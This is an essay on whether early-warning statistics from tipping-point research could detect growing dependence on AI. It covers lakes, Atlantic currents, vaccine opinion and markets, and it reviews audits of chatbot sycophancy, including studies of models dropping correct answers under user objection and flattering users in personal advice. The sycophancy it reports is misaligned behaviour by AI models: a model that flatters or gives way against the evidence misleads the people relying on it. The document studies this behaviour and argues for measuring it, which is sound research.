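The slowest recovery time gives a late warning because skill takes about 20 units to adjust however far away the fold is, and this hides the early signs. As the value of AI rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the slowest recovery time grows by only 6 per cent, although the share of AI users that would tip the population falls by half. At 0.9, more than nine tenths of the way from 0.6 to the fold near 0.925, recovery still takes less than twice as long as at 0.6. It then lengthens quickly, to 75 units at 0.92 and about 205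 at 0.924.

If one unit of time is about three and a half days, to match Krakauer's 48-day half-life for unpractised skills, the slowest recovery takes 70 days at 0.6, 115 days at 0.9 and 260 days at 0.92.

AI use by itself would give an earlier sign. If a free trial briefly drew in extra users without affecting anyone's skill, their number would fall back half as fast at 0.8 as at 0.6, because the advantage of going back to working alone would be about 0.2 instead of 0.4.

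Recovery of AI use also slows in a population that has no tipping point. With the crowding penalty at 1.25 instead of 0.25, the model has only one stable state at any value of AI, but the recovery time of AI use still rises from 2.5 units to about 8 as *b*ₐ goes from 0.6 to 0.9. Slower recovery of AI use would therefore show that AI was becoming a closer rival to unaided work, which people could probably tell without statistics. In this example, evidence specific to a fold comes late and mostly from the slowest recovery time.

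### How long a record has to be

The late warning is also hard to detect. For a record of *n* measurements, the standard error of the lag-1 autocorrelation, meaning its typical error due to chance, is about

√((1 − *φ*²)/*n*).

Suppose that one time unit in the model is a week. The half-life of an unpractised skill is then about 14 weeks, which fits the range of weeks to months that Frigerio and colleagues cite. Suppose also that researchers test people's unaided skill every week, and that the scores recover at the slowest rate. As *b*ₐ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the autocorrelation of the scores rises from 0.95 to 0.97. With 52 weekly scores, its standard error is about 0.04, twice the size of that rise.

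Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, give a formula for the length of record that would detect such a change with high probability. The circulation in the title is a system of Atlantic currents, but the formula is general. If the recovery rate falls from *λ*₀ to *λ*₁, the record must be longer than

2*q*²/[*φ*₀²(√*λ*₀ − √*λ*₁)²],

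where *φ*₀ is the original autocorrelation and *q* is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. Distinguishing the population at 0.9 from the same population at 0.6 would take about 2,500 weeks, or 48 years. At 0.92, where recovery is much slower, it would take about 530 weeks, or ten years. If skills had a half-life of 48 days, both records could be roughly half as long. The formula assumes that researchers already know the original autocorrelation well, which nobody does for any skill that AI affects.

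For the Atlantic, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found variance more reliable than autocorrelation, because detecting a rise in variance in their data took a window of about 50 years, compared with about 75 for autocorrelation. By their formula, variance has no such advantage here. The change at 0.9 would take about as long to detect with variance as with autocorrelation, and the change at 0.92 would take almost twice as long.

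Meanwhile, AI would have to stop improving. If the value of AI-assisted work rose from 0.6 to 1 over five years, it would go from 0.9 to the fold in 16 weeks. The population would need about twice that long to recover from a disturbance at 0.9, and measuring the slowing would take even longer.

More frequent testing would hardly help. Testing daily instead of weekly would give seven times as many scores but reduce the 2,500 weeks only to about 2,300, because each score would closely resemble the previous day's. The number of times the system has had the chance to recover matters more, and near the fold a single recovery can last more than a year. *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* (Brock and Carpenter, 2012) likewise reports that, in simulations, its indicators generally rose before a transition but became very uncertain close to it.

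Rising autocorrelation is harder to see than graphs of it can suggest. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) averages 10,000 simulated histories of each system, and the rise before the threshold is plain. In a single history, which is all a society has, the autocorrelation fluctuates so much that it is hard to interpret.

But a society contains many groups. If 100 similar schools tested their pupils every week for a year, the standard error of their average autocorrelation would be about 0.004, small enough to reveal a rise from 0.95 to 0.97. This assumes that the schools' results fluctuate independently. In reality the schools use the same few chatbots and their pupils talk to one another, so 100 schools might give no more information than 20 independent ones.

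Lade and Gross (2012), in *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, combine measurements with knowledge of a system's structure, which they suggest may also reduce the length of the record needed. For AI, researchers might measure separately how fast skills fade and how readily people copy each other, then calculate the recovery rate from the two. The result would depend on having the right model. A deliberate interruption may be most informative, because researchers know when it happened and how large it was, and can follow the recovery directly.

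### What the theory assumes

*Early warning signals* (2013), a review of methods in ecology, recommends first establishing whether a system belongs to a class in which the signals should appear, and only then choosing statistics to detect them. The standard theory requires the following:

- The system approaches its threshold gradually. If one large shock throws it over the hill, recovery may have been fast until the last moment.
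- The driver changes slowly compared with recovery, so that the system stays close to its stable state.
- The shocks are small, and their typical size and timing stay the same.
- The valley becomes flatter as it shrinks, unlike the ones that Titus and Watson describe.
- The measured quantity takes part in the slowest recovery. A record of AI use could miss most of the slowing in skill.

If any of these conditions fails, a society could tip without warning. Even if they all hold, a warning does not prove that there are two stable states. Scheffer and colleagues note that recovery also slows, though less strongly, near thresholds where a system changes steeply but reversibly. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, conclude that the signals alone cannot show what kind of transition is coming. Slower recovery of unaided skill would therefore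 be a good reason to run the experiment with two groups that start from different skill levels, which could show whether the change would be hard to reverse.

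## How well the warnings have worked

Warning signals have worked well in simulations and in an experiment in which researchers deliberately pushed a lake into a new state. In records collected for other purposes, they have often done little better than chance. Some results from human systems are promising, but most concern events that researchers chose after they had happened.

### Lakes

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a lake's food web over three summers. The lake began with many small fish and only 39 adult largemouth bass, which prey on them. The researchers added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake also held almost 1,300 young bass. As the small fish dwindled, larger algae-eating water fleas became more common. A nearby lake that bass already dominated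 served as a comparison.

Floating sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. The researchers calculated most of the signals from daily values over the preceding 28 days. For parts of summer 2009, the altered lake had much higher variance than the other lake, an autocorrelation close to 1 and a recovery rate close to zero. By about mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and amounts of algae, so the warning came more than a year before the change was complete.

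However, the change was already under way by then, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have stopped it. A later lake experiment suggests that early warnings can leave enough time to act. In 2017, Pace and colleagues reported that they had reversed a bloom of cyanobacteria by responding to them.

Carpenter and colleagues call the conditions of their experiment ideal. They added bass slowly relative to the plankton's response, they sampled often, and any storm or heatwave would have affected both lakes. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter adds that the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical everywhere.

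Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes regard shallow lakes as the ecosystems where theory gives the most reason to expect the signals. Yet *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) found that the signals did poorly on long-term plankton records from nine lakes around the world. The team first checked which abrupt changes looked like the crossing of a fold. To qualify, plankton numbers had to jump both over time and when plotted against temperature and nutrients, cluster around two values, and show some hysteresis. Only four of the 18 groups they examined (plant and animal plankton in each lake) met these conditions.

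They then tested the signals on 44 series that led up to such a shift and 242 that did not. For each method they used the data cleaning that worked best on the lakes that had tipped, which should have made the results look better than they would in practice. The most successful approach combined several kinds of plankton and correctly classified 59 per cent of monthly records and 71 per cent of yearly ones. Both figures are uncertain enough to be consistent with guessing. The classic method, a sliding window on a single series, correctly classified only 29 per cent of yearly records.

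A machine-learning model detected 92 per cent of the approaching shifts in monthly data, but it also gave false alarms for 80 per cent of the series with no shift approaching. A version trained on rescaled data gave false alarms for only 23 per cent of those series, but it detected only 12 per cent of the approaching shifts.

These failures do not refute the theory. The records covered a median of 17 years, so a typical yearly series had only 17 points. A single kind of plankton may not slow down even when the lake as a whole does, and O'Brien and colleagues had no information about which kinds to watch. They also describe their classification of the shifts as a best guess. But anyone monitoring a society would have similar problems, and would probably know less about the system than biologists know about lakes.

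### A date for the Atlantic

Researchers have monitored the Atlantic overturning circulation continuously only since 2004. To get a longer record, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in, and subtracted double the average global warming. They calculated variance and autocorrelation in 50-year windows, and both were above their earlier range in windows centred on about 1970 or later.

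Unlike most such studies, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen then estimated a date. They fitted the equation for a fold to the record, assumed that the driver was moving towards the threshold at a steady pace, and calculated when it would arrive. Their preprint gave 2057, with a 95 per cent range of 2034 to 2128. The published version kept 2057 but gave a range of 2025 to 2095, according to an interview with them in The Conversation.

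Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 artificial records from a system with no tipping point (*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, 2024). The method produced a tipping date for every record, and a simpler method based on autocorrelation did so for about three quarters of them. In these records, each random shock increasingly resembled the one before it, which raises autocorrelation even if the system recovers as fast as ever. A statistically convincing rise in autocorrelation may therefore be unrelated to a fold.

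The method worked well on artificial systems that were approaching a fold, as long as its other assumptions held. It predicted tipping too early when the shocks became more alike over time, and too late when measurements became more accurate, as ocean measurements have since the nineteenth century. A long survey of AI use could mislead in the same way if its questions or sample improved from year to year.

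Ben-Yami and colleagues accept that past data can reveal a loss of stability, but they object to extrapolating from that loss to predict when a system will tip, even if a tipping point exists. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether the collapses in climate simulations are jumps between two stable states or only temporary responses.

Researchers still disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) is approaching a tipping point. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) concludes that it is, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) finds no sign that the circulation has weakened so far. Both could be right, because a system can lose resilience without weakening. The forecast can't be counted as a success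 or a failure until the circulation collapses or the predicted dates pass.

### Vaccines and measles

The closest precedent for detecting a society's growing dependence on AI is a study of vaccination, where beliefs and behaviour also feed back on each other. In the winter of 2014–15, measles spread from Disneyland in California. In *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior*, Pananos, Bury and colleagues (2017) looked for signs that public support for the measles vaccine had been losing resilience before the outbreak.

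In their model, the share of people who favour the vaccine, *x*, changes at the rate

*κx*(1 − *x*)[*I* − *ω* + *δ*(2*x* − 1)].

Here *κ* is how quickly people learn from one another, *I* is the share of people infected, *ω* is how risky the vaccine seems compared with the disease, and *δ* is the strength of social norms. The last term pushes people towards whichever view is more common. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is the same copying term as in Frigerio and colleagues' model of skill and AI use.

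If there is no measles and nearly everyone favours the vaccine, the bracket is close to *δ* − *ω*. A small group of doubters then shrinks at the rate *κ*(*δ* − *ω*), so recovery slows to a halt as the perceived risk approaches the strength of the norm. In the equation, support keeps falling if the share of supporters drops below (1 + *ω*/*δ*)/2, which is 75 per cent when *ω* is half of *δ* and 95 per cent when it is nine tenths. Unlike most feedbacks in the AI models, this one limits itself, because an outbreak makes the disease seem more dangerous and wins people back to the vaccine.

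To test the model, Pananos and colleagues collected tweets about measles from March 2011 to October 2016. About 28,000 had GPS coordinates in the United States, and crowd workers sorted these into pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine and other. Software sorted two million tweets from users whose profiles gave an American location, and about 270,000 from users in California, in the same way. The researchers also used Google searches for "measles" and "MMR", the vaccine.

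In the Californian pro-vaccine tweets, variance, autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) all began to rise several years before the outbreak and fell after it. Nationally, variance rose in both sets of tweets, but autocorrelation rose only in the set with GPS coordinates and the coefficient of variation only in the other. Searches mostly showed the same rise and fall, more clearly in California than nationally.

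Autocorrelation was the least dependable signal. Among anti-vaccine tweets, it rose before the outbreak in only one of the three data sets. Among pro-vaccine tweets, it no longer rose when the researchers counted tweets by the week instead of by the day. They suggest that people forget online news within a day, so weekly counts are too coarse to show changes in how long they remember it. Even in the model, where the population was known to approach a tipping point and then retreat, each signal rose and fell as expected in only about two thirds of simulations.

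Pananos and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the population came close to a tipping point, then backed away because the outbreak frightened people. Vaccination rates did begin to recover before California tightened its rules. But support never collapsed, so the data would also fit a false alarm. The researchers found flat signals in simulated outbreaks far from the tipping point, which supports their interpretation only if the model is right.

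It is also unclear how much the statistics added. The share of Californian kindergarten pupils with the vaccine was already falling between 2010 and 2014, so that share alone gave a warning in those years.

Tweets are an uncertain measure of opinion as well. Of the tweets that took a side, 16 per cent were anti-vaccine in the set sorted by people, but 43 per cent were in the national set sorted by software. People who share their coordinates may hold different views, or people and software may classify tweets differently. A better test would use populations that did tip. In England and Wales, for instance, whooping cough vaccination fell to 30 per cent in the 1970s, but that was long before Twitter existed.

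*Agent Based Model of Anti-Vaccination Movements* describes a different pattern in one American and one Polish case, where anti-vaccine activity online came in sudden bursts separated by quiet periods. Averaging over longer periods hid how large the bursts were. If a burst of fear can push a population over the threshold, a slow loss of resilience may never appear in the record, or may appear too late to help.

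In *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026) simulated an epidemic and the posts people write about it. They scored each signal on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Under some kinds of random disturbance, the variance of reported cases scored almost 1. Signals from the posts scored between about 0.5 and 0.62, and they did no better when only people with reported infections posted.

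In this model, posts reflect the epidemic but do not affect it, whereas in the vaccination model opinions can tip. This may explain why the two studies differ, and it suggests that counting posts about chatbots would reveal little about dependence on AI unless those posts changed how people used it.

### Crashes, moods and conventions

The signals have had mixed results in stock markets, which have long records and frequent crashes. In 2016, Guttal and colleagues reported that five major American and European share indices showed no critical slowing down before the big crashes of the previous century, although they became more variable. The researchers concluded that growing random shocks had probably caused the crashes, without any fold nearby. In a 2019 paper, Diks and colleagues examined four crises from 1987 to 2008 and found some evidence of slowing before the crash of October 1987,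 but mixed results for the others. Rising variance might still be a useful warning of trouble in a market, but it would not show that the market had two stable states.

In 2014, van de Leemput and colleagues reported on healthy people and patients with depression who had recorded emotions such as cheerfulness and sadness several times a day. People whose emotions had higher autocorrelation and variance were more likely to shift later, either into depression or out of it. Because the study compared different people with each other, it does not show that an individual's moods slow down before a shift, which a warning requires.

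In 2016, Wichers and colleagues tested whether moods slow down before a relapse into depression by studying one man who recorded his moods for about eight months while he came off antidepressants. His moods slowed down before he relapsed, but a single patient who relapsed cannot show how often the same slowing occurs in people who stay well.

Laboratory experiments on social conventions support another kind of warning, based on counting people instead of timing recoveries. In these experiments, a group has to agree on something arbitrary, such as a name for a picture, while a minority insists on an alternative. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, report that Centola and colleagues demonstrated such tipping points in 2018, and that estimates of the minority needed to change the convention are typically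 20 to 30 per cent. In 2021, Andreoni and colleagues showed that measurable features of a group can predict where its tipping point lies, without relying on fluctuations shortly before the change.

Tipping thresholds measured in experiments do not transfer easily to societies. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) cites a threshold of 25 per cent from experiments with people, but real-world estimates ranging from 0.3 per cent for some linguistic, political and social changes to 40 per cent for the representation of women and men in leadership. The paper's own experiments used groups of AI agents that had to agree on a word. With one model, a committed minority of 3 per cent could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63 per cent. The threshold depended on which words were competing, so it was not a fixed property of the group.

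How long researchers wait also matters. In many of Shymanski and colleagues' simulations, where committed members moved around and met new neighbours, the whole population eventually switched. A group that seems safely below its threshold may just be changing slowly.

### Why successes are easy to find

Many reported successes come from systems that researchers chose because those systems had changed. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)*, for example, finds that the climate began to flicker more than a thousand years before two wet periods in Africa ended, with extreme events that lasted 20 to 80 years. To judge how useful the flickering was as a warning, researchers would also need to know how often the climate flickered in this way and then stayed wet.

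Boettiger and Hastings described this selection problem in their 2012 paper on the prosecutor's fallacy. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by arguing that someone who matches the evidence is probably guilty because an innocent person would rarely match it. But in a large city, several innocent people may match. Similarly, even if autocorrelation rose before nine out of ten collapses, most rises in autocorrelation might not precede a collapse.

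Collapses that happen by chance make the problem worse, because the series of shocks that causes them can itself look like a warning. A study can show how often the signals mislead only if it compares collapsed systems with ones that did not collapse, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Adding more collapsed systems does not help.

Even a good signal gives many false alarms if few systems are near a shift. Suppose researchers monitor 1,000 schools, 50 of which are close to tipping into dependence on AI. An alarm that catches 80 per cent of these schools goes off correctly in 40. If it also goes off by mistake in 20 per cent of the other 950, that adds 190 false alarms. Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or about 17 per cent, are correct.

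The table shows how this share changes under other assumptions. The last row uses the results of the most reliable single indicator in O'Brien and colleagues' monthly lake data.

| Schools near a shift | Shifts the alarm catches | Other schools it wrongly flags | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 4% |
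| 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 62% | 51% | 6% |

With the lake indicator, an alarm would raise the probability that a school is near a shift from 5 per cent to only 6. Most errors are false alarms at the many schools that are in no danger, so reducing false alarms would help far more than catching every approaching shift, which would make little difference.

Repeated monitoring produces more false alarms. If a safe school has a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm each term, and the terms are independent, about half of the safe schools will have had at least one after three terms. A second, different test of the schools that raised an alarm would help. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, 46 per cent of the schools flagged by both tests would be near a shift, although the two tests together would miss 18 of the 50 schools that are near one. Variance and autocorrelation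 from the same record would not count as two such tests, because the same chance fluctuation can raise both.

An alarm that is right one time in six can still be useful if the response is easy and does little harm. It might justify testing pupils' unaided skill more thoroughly, but probably not banning AI. The absence of an alarm would be more informative, since only about 1 per cent of the schools without one would be near a shift.

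### What the successful cases have in common

The bass experiment is the clearest success, but the researchers already had good reason to expect a shift. Earlier experiments and a model of that lake had shown how the food web would change and which measurements would respond. Andreoni and colleagues likewise used knowledge of how a group works to predict tipping points. Signals have done worst where researchers lacked such knowledge, as with the plankton records. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that rarely detected abrupt responses to small changes in conditions, which is another reason not to assume a threshold.

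Successful studies also measured something that was part of the change, at intervals shorter than its recovery time. Chlorophyll responds strongly to the food web, and daily values were frequent enough to track it. Daily tweet counts were only just frequent enough, because the signal disappeared in weekly counts. Few systems have records this good. According to *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (2026), most research on tipping points is still theoretical because long, continuous data are scarce.

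In the bass experiment, the driver also moved slowly, and outside shocks did not grow. Shocks to the stock markets probably did grow, which may be why the markets' variance rose without any slowing.

The feature most often missing from studies of people is a comparison case. Carpenter and colleagues could rule out the weather as the cause of their warning because the second lake had the same weather and showed no warning. Pananos and colleagues had no such comparison, but they argue that growth in the number of Twitter users cannot explain their results because the signals fell again after the outbreak. A stronger check would have been to examine a state where confidence in the vaccine held steady. If the variance of tweets had risen there too, the cause would more likely have been a change in Twitter than a loss of resilience.

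## Signals in AI products and in how people use them

In the bass experiment, sensors measured the lake's algae every five minutes. AI companies' logs are similarly detailed, recording what users ask, what the chatbot replies and when users return. Outside researchers can question the models, but they usually learn about real conversations only from what companies publish. The easiest signals to obtain therefore describe the AI and reveal little about whether people could manage without it. Most are also level signals.

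### The same questions for every model

The simplest audit is to ask each new model the same questions and measure how far the answers favour the user. Conlon and Schwardmann did this with 102 models and found no upward trend since 2024. They sent each model 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions, with the user leaning a different way in each of the two. The share of arguments on the user's side fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, which could easily be chance. Judging by their significance test, a rise of about 1.3 points a year would also fit the data. Even at that rate, the share would take more than ten years to rise by 15 points, the gap between the extra-flattering chatbot and the ordinary one in their experiment.

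A steady rise in sycophancy across several companies' models would be worrying, particularly if it included the models that people get by default. But a change in how the replies are scored could also produce an apparent rise. Conlon and Schwardmann used an AI model as a judge to count the arguments, and they had to use a newer judge for models added after April 2026 because the old one was no longer available. If the new judge classifies arguments as supportive more readily, all later models will look more sycophantic. Rescoring saved replies from older models with the new judge would reveal this.

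A real rise could also go unnoticed. In 27 per cent of cases, the judge found no arguments for either side, so the researchers entered a neutral score of 50 per cent. If new models asked more questions before giving any arguments, their scores would move towards neutral, however much they flattered users later in the conversation.

AI companies also audit their own models and publish some of the results in system cards, the test reports released with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes about 4,100 sessions in which an AI investigator probed the model in simulated situations and an AI judge scored its behaviour. The audit defined sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", and the new model showed less of it than earlier ones. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise reports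 a marked improvement over Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Both new models were also somewhat more discouraging, dismissive or moralising than a predecessor. A low sycophancy score does not guarantee fair judgement, because a model that finds fault with everyone would also score low. Anthropic warns that the scores depend on which situations it tests and are mainly useful for comparing models. New cards appear every few months, but Anthropic also adds new situations to the audit, so a trend across successive cards would reflect changes in the test as well as in the models.

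### Holding on to a right answer

In another kind of audit, the tester objects to the model's answer and asks again. This test matters for sycophantic dependence because a model that drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects cannot correct that user.

The habit of giving up an answer when the user objects seems to come from the later stages of training, which turn a model that continues text into an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined 13 versions of openly available models. The habit was largely absent in versions that had not yet gone through those stages and present in every version that had. If the user named an alternative, most of the versions with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Companies choose how to do this training, so the test should pick up changes in what they reward.

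Models vary widely in how often they give up a correct answer when shown an argument for a wrong one. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models exam questions from 57 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong answer, without suggesting that the user disagreed. Depending on the model, between 17.5 and 97.3 per cent of correct answers were abandoned; the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was 23.4 per cent. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the smallest model gave up 64 per cent, a medium one 39 per cent and the largest 17.5 per cent. A company that moved its free users to a smaller model to save money could therefore make its chatbot much more likely to give way, even if it wasn't trying to win users' approval.

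Changing an answer can also improve it, so the test has to count changes in both directions. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured both in two small models. User objections turned right answers into wrong ones about 42 per cent of the time, while the same objections corrected wrong answers only 12.5 to 14 per cent of the time. At these rates, a model that first got 80 of 100 questions right would end up with about 49 right if the user objected to every answer.

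### Why scores from different tests cannot be compared

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this. Huang and Zhang tested 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each replay contained a question, the model's answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. Because some models often change their answers without any objection, Huang and Zhang measured how much more often each model changed its answer with the user's line than without it.

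The study used 240 short moral stories to compare users who stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently with users who mildly disputed the answer without offering another. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of objection added to the share of changed verdicts.

| Model | User states the opposite verdict | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
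| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the ranking under one kind of objection was almost unrelated to the ranking under the other. The same pattern appeared with 80 new stories and reworded objections.

Sycophancy scores from different tests don't belong in the same series. Anthropic's own audit found the newer of the two Sonnet models much less sycophantic. In Huang and Zhang's test, the newer model gave way far more often to a stated opinion and far less often to mild doubt. These results don't contradict each other, because Anthropic scored unprompted praise and agreement in many situations, while Huang and Zhang measured the effect of a single sentence on moral verdicts. But researchers who used one test for the old model and another for the new one could have reported almost any trend.

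The average score on a single test can also be misleading. Huang and Zhang found that a stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on close calls, where a model's own answers varied, than on questions it always answered the same way. Suppose a model gives way on 50 per cent of close calls and 10 per cent of other questions. If a quarter of the questions are close calls, its average is 20 per cent. If only a tenth are close calls for a later model, its average would be 14 per cent, even though it gives way just as often on close calls.

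A fixed set of questions may also miss the weak spots of newer models, in which case the score would improve even though the models were only giving way on different questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed models through training and looked for the questions on which a finished model gave way most under pressure. For one large open model, a list drawn from its own previous training stage was 90 per cent correct, while a list from a sibling model with the same base but different later training was at most 50 per cent correct. An audit could keep a fixed core of questions to track the trend, add new ones each time, and check whether both sets give similar results.

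Huang and Zhang also set arithmetic problems, where a changed answer is either a correction or a mistake. After most kinds of polite objection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation, and when it did, it nearly always got the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when users stated the opposite of its answer, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. A model that changes its answers more often may just have become better at finding its own errors. It would be worrying if, from one release to the next, models abandoned more right answers without correcting more wrong ones.

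### AI judges against human judges

Questions about personal advice often have no correct answer, so the natural test is to compare a model's response with what other people would say. Cheng and colleagues provide a baseline from 2025, when models sided with 51 per cent of the posters whom a forum had blamed. Anyone with access to the models can repeat this test, because the posts and verdicts already exist. However, newer models may have learned the forum's verdicts during training, which would bring their answers closer to the forum's without making them any fairer to people who describe a new quarrel.

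Human judgments can change too. If people got used to flattering replies, they might judge one another more leniently, and the gap between AI and human judges would shrink even as dependence on sycophantic AI grew. Researchers could detect this by asking a new panel each year to judge the same posts. They could then compare both the AI's verdicts and the new panel's with the original human verdicts to see whether the AI, people or both had changed. Changing social norms could also alter the panels' verdicts, so it would help to compare heavy users of AI with people who rarely use it.

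When there is no forum verdict to compare replies against, someone has to rate them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* offers a questionnaire, developed in four studies, that both people and AI raters can use. It separately measures three aspects of sycophancy, including excitement and obsequiousness. Raters tended to like replies that scored high on excitement, but not those that scored high on obsequiousness. A company could therefore cut the fawning that annoys users and keep the enthusiasm, and complaints would fall even if the chatbot agreed with users as often as before.

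A cruder measure, which depends less on the rater's taste, is whether a chatbot mentions the other person in a quarrel or considers that person's point of view. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic chatbot was less likely to do either. This is easy to count in thousands of replies, though a company could train a model to mention the other person and still side with the user.

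### What people ask, and what they do with the answer

Companies' own logs provide the closest evidence of how people respond, which none of these audits shows. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, reduced to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users. In roughly 6 per cent of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these requests, 27 per cent were about health, 26 per cent careers, 12 per cent relationships and 11 per cent money.

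An AI classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of Claude's conversations about personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. By these figures, relationships account for about a third of all sycophantic guidance. A change in what people ask about could therefore be mistaken for a change in Claude's behaviour. If the share of questions about relationships doubled and Claude behaved as before, the overall rate would rise from 9 to about 11 per cent.

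The share of people who ask AI for personal guidance is a level signal, like the survey figures on teenagers and young adults. It is worth tracking, but a rise would be ambiguous. Some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. If more such people used AI, reliance would grow without displacing any human advice. The study also covers politics poorly because it left out requests for information or general opinions, which would probably include a voter's question about which party has the better tax plan.

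A more direct signal is whether people still seek support elsewhere. In Anthropic's sample, 22 per cent mentioned having done so, for example from friends, family, professionals or websites. If this share fell for several years among similar users with similar problems, people might be relying less on independent sources of correction. The true share is probably higher, because people can ask others for advice without telling Claude. The share could also appear to fall because users write shorter messages, or because they don't repeat what a chatbot has stored from earlier conversations.

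Logs also show how often people object to an answer. Users objected to what Claude said in 21 per cent of the conversations about relationships, against an average of 15 per cent in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of the conversations with objections, twice the rate in conversations without them. This makes objections hard to interpret, because a user who objects may be checking the AI's reasoning or pressing it to take their side. Fewer objections could mean that users had become less critical, that the answers had improved or that the chatbot agreed with them from the start. Human judges would have to rate a sample of the disputed answers to tell these explanations apart. Requests for criticism would be easier to interpret, and a company could count them in the same way.

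The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of data over time. Anthropic's study is a snapshot of different users of one chatbot, so it cannot show whether someone who asked about a partner in March was still asking every week a year later. A panel survey could follow the same people and record whether they kept using AI for a kind of problem, and whom else they asked. It could also borrow a method from Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants read about a decision and then said whether they wanted AI help with it, knowing that their choice might take effect. Repeating this every year would measure reliance better than asking people to remember how often they use AI.

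### Whether users leave

The feedback between flattery and reliance is strongest if users leave when a model becomes less agreeable and companies respond by making it agreeable again. OpenAI provided a natural test when it withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. OpenAI had meant to retire it in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. OpenAI could use its logs to count how many of GPT-4o's regular users switched to another of its models, used ChatGPT less or stopped altogether. These figures would be hard to interpret because OpenAI withdrew four other models at the same time, and people may miss a familiar model for reasons other than its flattery.

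A randomised test would be clearer. A company could give similar groups of users more or less agreeable versions of a model and compare how many were still using each version after a month. If the more agreeable version kept more users, and the company repeatedly chose such versions for release, that would be direct evidence of the feedback. The test would measure how much extra use a given amount of flattery brings, and the company's later releases would show how much flattery it adds in response. Together, these figures would show how strong the feedback was.

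Tracking retention from release to release would not be enough, because new models differ in many ways and users may stay longer just because the product is better. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o, but the newer model's appeal did not come from greater sycophancy.

AI companies already run live tests before releases but publish little about them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that "online experimentation" showed no increase in undesirable responses concerning emotional reliance, but gives no figures. It does give scores from simulated conversations designed to be difficult, in which 96.1 per cent of replies from the updated GPT-5.6 Sol followed OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9 per cent for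 the previous ChatGPT model. OpenAI considers the two broadly comparable on this measure.

These scores measure how a chatbot behaves with users who seem to be growing attached to it, not how many such users there are. The card's contents list no sycophancy test, although OpenAI promised in 2025 to run one before future releases. OpenAI may well have run one without publishing the result. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI warns in both cards that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable, so these results can't simply be combined into a trend.

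Anthropic's study of personal guidance shows that a company can also try to make its models less sycophantic. After finding so much sycophancy in conversations about relationships, Anthropic created training examples from the situations that had provoked it. It then had newer models continue real conversations in which older ones had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Claude Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, though Anthropic cannot say how much of this was due to the new training. To find out whether it lost users because of the change, the company would have to compare how often people returned to each version.

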